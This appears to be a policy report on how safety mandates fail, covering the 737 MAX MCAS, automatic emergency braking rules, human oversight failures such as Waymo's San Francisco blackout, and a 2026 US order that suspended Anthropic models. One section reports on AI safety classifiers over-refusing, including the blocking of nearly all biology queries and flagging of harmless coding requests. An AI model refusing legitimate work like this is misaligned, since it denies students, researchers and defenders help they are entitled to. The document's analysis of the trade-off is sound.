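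Four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the alert, about 1 in 13, experienced delays. The trial did not establish how many cases of bleeding the alert prevented, so this harm cannot be compared with the benefit, and Strom and Schinnar accept that the balance is unclear. The board's decision was still reasonable, because the delays were happening to identifiable patients while the benefit remained an estimate.

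The case is a voluntary counterpart to a safety mandate, since nobody had required the hospitals to install the alert. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported after the trial that a pharmacist had gone back to phoning whoever ordered both drugs. Unlike the pop-up, a pharmacist can ask why a patient needs a drug.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

An automatic correction goes further than a hard stop because it acts on the system directly. For example, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

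Boeing added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose was high, the engine housings produced extra lift that tended to raise it further. The control column then became easier to pull as the aircraft approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. US certification rules require the opposite, so that pilots feel increasing resistance before the aircraft stalls. MCAS restored the required feel by lowering the nose.

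MCAS relied on a vane on the side of the nose that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these vanes, but the software used only one on each flight. If that vane gave a false high reading, the failure developed as follows.

1. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.
2. The pilots could interrupt the movement and reverse it with switches on the control column.
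3. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could activate again if the reading was still high.
4. If the pilots did not fully undo each movement, the nose-down effect accumulated until they could no longer hold the nose up.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Its captain had countered MCAS more than 20 times. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The crew had cut power to the stabiliser motor, as Boeing had instructed after the first crash, but they could not move the stabiliser by hand at high speed. They restored the power, and MCAS activated again.

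The base-rate calculation applies here too. Airliners rarely come close to a stall in normal service, so when one vane indicates that the nose is dangerously high, the vane may well be at fault. That is why a second, independent reading would have been valuable.

How much the certification rules contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes is disputed. Boeing installed MCAS only to meet a handling standard in those rules, and regulators later accepted that the aircraft could keep flying and land safely with MCAS inoperative. The standard still had a sound purpose, since light control forces make it easier to stall an aircraft by accident.

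Others put more weight on Boeing's wish to spare airlines the cost of new pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report quotes notes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could increase certification and training requirements. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. But the Ethiopian Airlines crew had received information about MCAS, which suggests secrecy alone cannot explain both crashes.

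Boeing's design decisions explain more about the crashes than any other factor. During development, the company let MCAS move the stabiliser about four times as far and removed a second condition for activation, which was that the plane be under the forces of a tight turn. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within a few seconds. In both crashes, the faulty vane also set off a stall warning and conflicting airspeed and altitude alerts, which made the real problem harder to identify. Investigators also found errors by maintenance staff and crews, and the US National Transportation Safety Board argued that Ethiopia's final report gave too little attention to the pilots' performance.

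The repair is the best evidence in the dispute. Since 2020, MCAS has compared the readings from both vanes and shut itself off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The redesigned aircraft meets the same handling rules, so the rules did not require any of the features that made MCAS deadly, and the case is classed as "driven by compliance".

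### Automatic emergency braking

In May 2024 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, adopted a standard requiring automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises its main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph if it is about to hit a vehicle and at up to 45 mph if it is about to hit a pedestrian. NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

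A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. The standard therefore includes two tests for false activation, both at 50 mph. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, in either test. These tests can catch a crude fault, but a system that brakes falsely once in 10,000 miles would almost certainly pass both. When NHTSA proposed the rule, it acknowledged that the tests were only a baseline and argued that manufacturers already had strong reasons to avoid false braking.

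The carmakers' main objection was to the ban on any contact at high speed. They argued that cars would have to brake much earlier than drivers expect, which could cause rear-end crashes. A simplified calculation shows where the difficulty lies. A car travelling at speed v towards a stationary vehicle, with braking deceleration a, must start to brake no later than

t = v / (2a)

before it would hit the vehicle. With a = 8 metres per second squared, this is about 0.8 seconds at 30 mph and 1.7 seconds at 62 mph. Swerving two metres to the side takes about one second at either speed, if the car accelerates sideways at 4 metres per second squared. At 30 mph, the system can wait until it is too late to swerve. At 62 mph it has to brake while an attentive driver could still steer around the obstacle, and it will sometimes brake for a driver who was about to do so.

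NHTSA replied that the standard was achievable, pointing to a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid that had passed its tests with a vehicle ahead. This result answers the claim that no car could comply, but it does not show how often such a car brakes falsely over years of use. In November 2024, the agency responded to the manufacturers' petitions in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). It clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in a pedestrian test, removed superfluous wording and rejected the other requests. John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called the decision "disastrous", and the association asked a federal appeals court to review the rule in January 2025.

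The court paused the case the following month while the new administration reviewed the standard. Harris and colleagues report that in March 2026 the Department of Transportation said it was preparing to amend parts of the rule and give most manufacturers two more years. As of late April 2026, the deadline was still September 2029.

False braking already occurs in cars on the road. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unexpected braking. No law required automatic braking in these cars, but carmakers had agreed in 2016 to make it standard. Once the standard applies, the same fault will be in a function that the law requires, although manufacturers will still choose the sensors and software. Reports of false braking per million miles would be a more useful check than further tests with steel plates, because they would cover situations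 that no test designer had thought of.

### AI filters that block legitimate work

Developers of AI models face the same trade-off when they screen requests for dangerous content. They often use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what a user asks and what the model produces. A false alarm results in over-blocking, where the system refuses to help a student or a security engineer with legitimate work.

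Average rates of over-blocking can be very low. In January 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that a set of classifiers raised the share of refused requests in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, they reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, 100 million requests produce 50,000 refusals. If 100 of those requests were dangerous and the classifiers caught them all, only 1 refusal in 500 would be justified.

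An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. If 1% of requests concern biology and all the refusals are among them, an overall rate of 0.05% means that 5% of biology requests are refused.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a more extreme example. Its classifiers send certain requests to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Anthropic product executive Dianne Penn as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later confirmed that the company had blocked almost all biology queries at launch. The company preferred this to delaying the whole model for weeks or months, since misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

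In August, Anthropic released a more precise biology classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Users can now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and many clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Fable 5 is still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The 85% is a relative reduction, and Anthropic did not publish the share of legitimate biology requests that the classifier still blocks.

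After a US government order led Anthropic to suspend the model in June, the company worked with the government on a new, stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, again without giving a rate. The original filters were a "voluntary counterpart", but the stricter one is best graded "driven by compliance", because Anthropic built it in response to the order. When the classifier flags a request, Anthropic notifies the user and a weaker model answers, which limits the harm. The weaker model is good enough for many coding questions, but not for a defender who needs the stronger model to find a flaw before an attacker does.

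A regulator can limit both kinds of error. A Chinese technical standard for generative AI services, issued in 2024, requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Chinese regulators use the standard when they assess services before release, so the filters are in effect required by law. Much of the forbidden content is political, so the standard is partly an instrument of censorship. Limiting wrongful refusals is still a useful idea for safety rules, but a 5% limit is far too loose when dangers are rare. If 1 request in 10,000 were dangerous, a filter that only just met both limits would be right in about 1 of every 530 refusals.

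## What happens when a rule requires a human to approve or take over?

Stops, warnings and filters all make mistakes, so lawmakers often require a person to check the machine. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, monitor or be able to override an automated decision. Requiring someone to be present does not guarantee any of the conditions this arrangement needs to work. The person must have enough time, the right information, the necessary skill, the authority to overrule the machine, and few enough cases to give each one proper attention.

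The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why these conditions are hard to meet. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, often the hardest part, to the operator. An operator who only watches loses practice, yet has to take over just when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to act.

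In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. He found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms. Green proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this case before the agency could go ahead. His proposal would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones, and no trial of the oversight can reproduce every emergency, but agencies would have to find out how many of the algorithm's errors a person catches.

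### Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. Sometimes the car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can safely cross, and it waits for the answer. The assistant advises the car over a data link but does not steer it.

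For most of the afternoon this worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 p.m., according to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. The assistants fell behind, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

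Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. It had at first withheld the number as a trade secret, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Some cars stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco points out, so the accounts that reported 1,500 stalled cars misread the figure. Waymo says that ordinary congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops, and that more than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

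The remaining stops and some of the long waits had serious effects. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders had to move two more. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's emergency director says dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

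Waymo's account suggests that the cars' mobile connection worked during the blackout but too few people were available to answer. If so, a backup network would not have helped. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) had earlier reported that experts suspected the blackout had cut the connection. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars.

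KQED reports about 70 remote assistants for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars. One person for about every 43 cars may be plenty on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at the same time, but a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

An invented example shows how a backlog grows. Suppose that 50 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, so that together they clear 100 a minute, and that 120 requests a minute arrive for an hour. Then

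backlog = (120 − 100) × 60 = 1,200 requests

delay = 1,200 / 100 = 12 minutes

Demand exceeds capacity by only a fifth, but the last car in the queue waits 12 minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds. If requests then fall to 80 a minute, the assistants need another hour to clear the backlog.

Waiting cars can also block other cars, which then need help too. If every 100 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute, the backlog after an hour is about 1,640 instead of 1,200. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures of the blackout showed robotaxis blocking one another. He speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would explain.

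In the example, ten more assistants would be enough to keep up with demand, as would software that let the cars handle one in six of these situations without asking. Waymo relied mainly on better software. It can now mark an area as blacked out so cars there send fewer requests, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

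### What California required of Waymo

*Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which California's Department of Motor Vehicles published together with its rules for cars in commercial service, was in force during the blackout and required two kinds of remote contact. A driverless car needed a communication link with its remote operator, "if any", to report its location and status and to let passengers talk to the operator after a dangerous failure. Companies also had to give first responders a plan explaining how to reach a remote operator at any time while the car was operating.

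Neither requirement made cars ask for permission at a dark traffic signal. Waymo writes that it introduced these confirmations itself, "out of an abundance of caution", when it had far fewer cars. They are therefore a "voluntary counterpart" to a rule requiring human approval, though such a rule could easily produce the same backlog. Remote contact for first responders was "required by law", but the 53-minute wait is an example of a rule that did not work rather than one that created a new way to fail.

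In April 2026, California revised its rules to require companies that use remote assistants to train and certify them. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies this requirement to cars in commercial service. Companies must also describe how they assign requests and decide how many assistants they need, but the DMV's section on remote assistants sets no minimum number. Since 1 July 2026, companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This limit addresses the dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold, but if the same people answer both the hotline and the cars, responding to officials faster will make the cars wait longer.

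The new reporting rules also have a gap. Companies must tell the DMV about a car that stops in a traffic lane only if somebody has to retrieve or drive it. They don't have to report a car that blocks an intersection for ten minutes and drives off once an assistant replies, so most of the December stops would not have appeared in these reports. The Public Utilities Commission's measure does include them, because it covers stops of two minutes or more.

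Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophe. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that she and Koopman both favour extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. The size threshold is sensible because Waymo's confirmation step, like Germany's solar inverters, became a hazard only when many units acted at once.

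Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again on 4 July 2026. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the mayor then asked the state for standards covering emergencies and major events. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes a congressman's proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders. By then, the city's complaints included cars with flat batteries, which the repair made after the blackout was not meant to address.

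### The safety driver in Tempe

Waymo's remote assistants had too much to do, whereas the safety driver in a car Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, had almost nothing to do except watch. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened.

1. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.
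2. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point, called action suppression, so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms.
3. After the pause, the software was allowed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the test system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, and its braking system prevented the collision in 17 of them.

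Uber relied on the safety driver to cover these gaps, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one. The driver's phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its drivers too little and not doing enough about complacency. Bainbridge's argument implies that people who watch a mostly reliable machine are likely to become complacent.

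Suppressing false alarms can be reasonable, but here it removed protection that the driver then had to provide, and the system's alert came far too late for her to act on. An attentive driver might still have seen Herzberg without any alert. Arizona had few rules for such tests, and Uber chose this division of work, so the case is best graded "voluntary counterpart". After the crash, Uber made the car less dependent on one person's attention by removing the one-second pause, keeping Volvo's emergency braking on and putting a second person back in the car.

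### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

People can pay attention and still not know whether they or the machine should have the final say. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system, which European rules had required on large airliners since 2000. When two aircraft come too close, the systems coordinate their advice so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

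An air traffic controller in Zurich was working two screens alone while his colleague rested. He noticed late that a Tupolev and a Boeing were on a collision course, and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the planes' collision-avoidance systems advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the system, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

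The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had relied on the same source of instructions. The controller could not see the systems' advice on his screen. Maintenance that night had disabled a visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines, so a controller in Germany who saw the danger could not reach him.

German investigators found that the international rules and the operators' instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and the collision-avoidance system as an additional aid. Authorities had required a second source of urgent commands without consistently making clear which took precedence. The same conflict had already nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001, when one crew followed a controller and the other followed the system.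 About 100 people were injured in the evasive manoeuvre.

In November 2003, ICAO stated explicitly that pilots must follow the system's advice even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The European Union later required a version of the system that is better at reversing its advice if one aircraft does not comply.

The equipment that gave the conflicting command was "required by law". Without it, the Boeing would probably have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below. But the same equipment protects aircraft when a controller makes a mistake or notices a conflict too late, so ICAO kept it and changed the procedure. The new procedure took the final say away from the controller, which runs against the intuition behind many oversight rules. That makes sense when only seconds are left and the equipment on both aircraft has better information than the controller does.

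### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In medicine, the human reviewer usually has more time but may agree with the machine too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, and the EU AI Act's article on human oversight names it explicitly. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 2023 by asking 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main part of the experiment, the researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong.

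| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results matter for any safety case that counts the human as an independent check. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 1% of cases and a reviewer judges 80% of cases correctly. If the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the AI's, both would be wrong in 0.2% of cases. If the reviewer corrects only 20% of the AI's errors, as the inexperienced radiologists did, the figure is 0.8%, four times as high. Neither figure counts correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. The experiment took place outside normal practice and used far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, so its percentages may not hold in a clinic.

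Newer research suggests training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial led by Ihsan Qazi, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnosed written cases with the help of a language model. Those given advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given advice without such errors.

Relying on a machine may also weaken the skill a human needs to check it. In a study also published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined the work of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. This is the most direct clinical evidence so far for the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, but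 the study was not a randomised trial. A heavier workload or a change in the patients may explain part of the drop, because the number of examinations had risen and, even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients.

### Where human review has helped

Human review can catch errors when people have information that the machine lacks. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported such a case in 2020 from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. An algorithm gave staff a risk score for each report, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against what they learned from the call and other records.

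In MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, but radiologists still decided which women to recall. Among about 106,000 women, this approach found 29% more cancers than standard screening, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44% less reading work for radiologists. The trial did not test the software without radiologists, so it cannot show how much their review added. It does show that a well-designed combination of software and radiologists can improve screening even if automation bias occurs.

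In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues compared the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to be less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better. A blanket rule requiring human approval would therefore improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others.

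How a person receives the machine's advice can also matter. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a judge who must write down reasons before seeing an algorithm's risk score. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that measures of this kind reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, although participants liked them less. Such measures also take time, so a regulator that requires them without more staff could create the kind of backlog that stranded the robotaxis.

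### The person who takes the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it.

Htin applies the idea to Tempe, where the safety driver was charged with negligent homicide. Prosecutors had already decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case only partly fits Elish's description. The driver could have braked at any time, and watching the road was her job. But she had no say in the one-second pause, the disabled Volvo brakes or the decision to make her work alone.

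The person closest to an accident does not always take all the blame. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at Skyguide, the company responsible for air traffic control at Zurich, of negligent homicide over the Überlingen collision. A man who lost his wife and children in the crash had murdered the controller three years earlier.

A rule that requires human approval can strengthen the incentive that worries Elish. If a company can comply by putting an employee's name on each decision, it has less reason to find out whether the employee can detect errors. Htin would hold a company negligent for putting somebody in this position unless it designed the system around human abilities and trained that person to handle the system's failures. Regulators could also require companies to mix cases with known errors in with the real ones and record how many the reviewers catch. Airport security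 already does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage.

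## What happened when a US order took two AI models offline in June 2026?

A government can also directly order a product stopped after people have begun to use it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department did this to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that use it to find security flaws before attackers do.

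A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

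Anthropic took the models down within hours, so a cooperative company can evidently withdraw a model quickly when the model runs on servers that the company or its partners control. Stopping a model that other people have copied, or one whose developer refuses to comply, would be much harder. The order was an improvised security measure against one company, whereas the shutdown bill introduced in July 2026 would set standing rules.

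### A restriction by nationality

The order applied to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online service can use an internet address to estimate a user's location, but not their nationality.

Identifying most foreign users would not have been enough to comply with the order. Suppose that a service has 50 million foreign users and a quick check identifies 99% of them. The other 500,000 would still have access, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). The only immediate way to block every foreign user was to switch the models off for everyone, so Americans lost access to models that the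 order allowed them to use. Those affected included analysts at the National Security Agency, which hires only US citizens. Defense One (2026) reported that parts of the agency lost Mythos 5, though it may have kept earlier versions under prior arrangements.

The government may have wanted this result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were trying to block Fable 5 for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. An official's account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) supports this reading. The administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and the official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems' defences. If Transformer is right, the loss of access for Americans was the purpose of the order, not an unforeseen side effect. But no published document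 shows what officials expected Anthropic to do.

The suspension is graded *required by law* for foreign nationals, because an official order imposed it, though lawyers dispute the order's legal basis. For everyone else it is graded *driven by compliance*, because the order did not require it but Anthropic had little choice.

Lutnick's second letter let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations without checking their users' nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his decision to exempt a list of named organisations "and their foreign national employees". *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, puts the list at about 100 operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the other model, but it came back first because the government could name the organisations that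 would use it.

The second letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the first had shut out two weeks earlier. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) had warned that export controls might keep researchers away from the model they were needed to fix. OpenAI's engineers had a similar problem in December 2024, when the overload they were trying to repair locked them out of the control plane. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published how many researchers lost access or whether this delayed the repair.

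### Export law and a hosted model

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

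The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used it to restrict foreign nationals from every country, including allies, a step Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

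Lawyers also disagree about whether using a hosted model is an export. When somebody in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, only the answer crosses the border, while the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on the provider's servers. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department advised that remote access to cloud software is not in itself an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the government lacked that power.

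The government would probably reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Programmers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein thinks it is more plausible to argue that some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. Even then, a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

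The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Lutnick cited the risk from foreign military intelligence but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Two days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked him for the evidence. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted and who would decide (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

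Fable 5's customers did not know how long the outage would last. They had only an anonymous official's remark that the government might be ready in a few weeks, so they could not tell whether to wait or rebuild their products around another model. Traders in New York, by contrast, know that a trading halt ends after 15 minutes. When Lutnick eased the order, he reserved the right to change its scope and the list of approved organisations at any time.

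On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for the court to act.

### What customers lost

Fable 5 was offline for more than 18 days, or about 440 hours. A service with 99.95% availability would take about a century to accumulate that much downtime. But most customers had another model to use. Amazon told its customers that all other models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, were unaffected, according to a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026), a platform for software developers, withdrew Fable 5 from its Copilot coding assistant but kept the other Claude models.

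The models' newness also limited the disruption. Few companies can build a product around a model in three days, and business customers on GitHub could not use Fable 5 until an administrator enabled it. The cost of a stop, C in the break-even formula for automatic stops, was therefore unusually low. The same order a year after launch, or one covering all of Anthropic's models, could have been far more disruptive, but there is no way to estimate how much more from the events of June.

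The best available numbers come from OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many companies' models. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) compares each company's share of the text developers sent.

| Company | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
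| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| Xiaomi | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Z.ai | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |

The post concludes that Anthropic lost market share because of the suspension, mostly to Z.ai, a Chinese company. But Z.ai released a cheap new coding model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, and MiniMax lost more share than Anthropic without any government order against it. Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5%, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) a week, and was still roughly a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5's launch. The suspension probably reduced Anthropic's traffic, but these figures don't show how much of the drop was due to the new competitor instead. OpenRouter's users can also switch models more easily than a large company with a contract and a security review.

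Legion, an American company whose software developers work in Canada, described a much more serious loss. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". But Legion had to allege serious harm to obtain an injunction, and it had used Fable 5 for at most three days. Its Canadian developers would probably have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality.

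Most of the other reported harm was only predicted. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, thought the suspension would give defenders less time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. Her prediction is plausible, but nobody has publicly linked a successful attack or a missed patch to the suspension. Some security experts were less concerned. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports their advice that the people who protect industrial equipment did not need Mythos.

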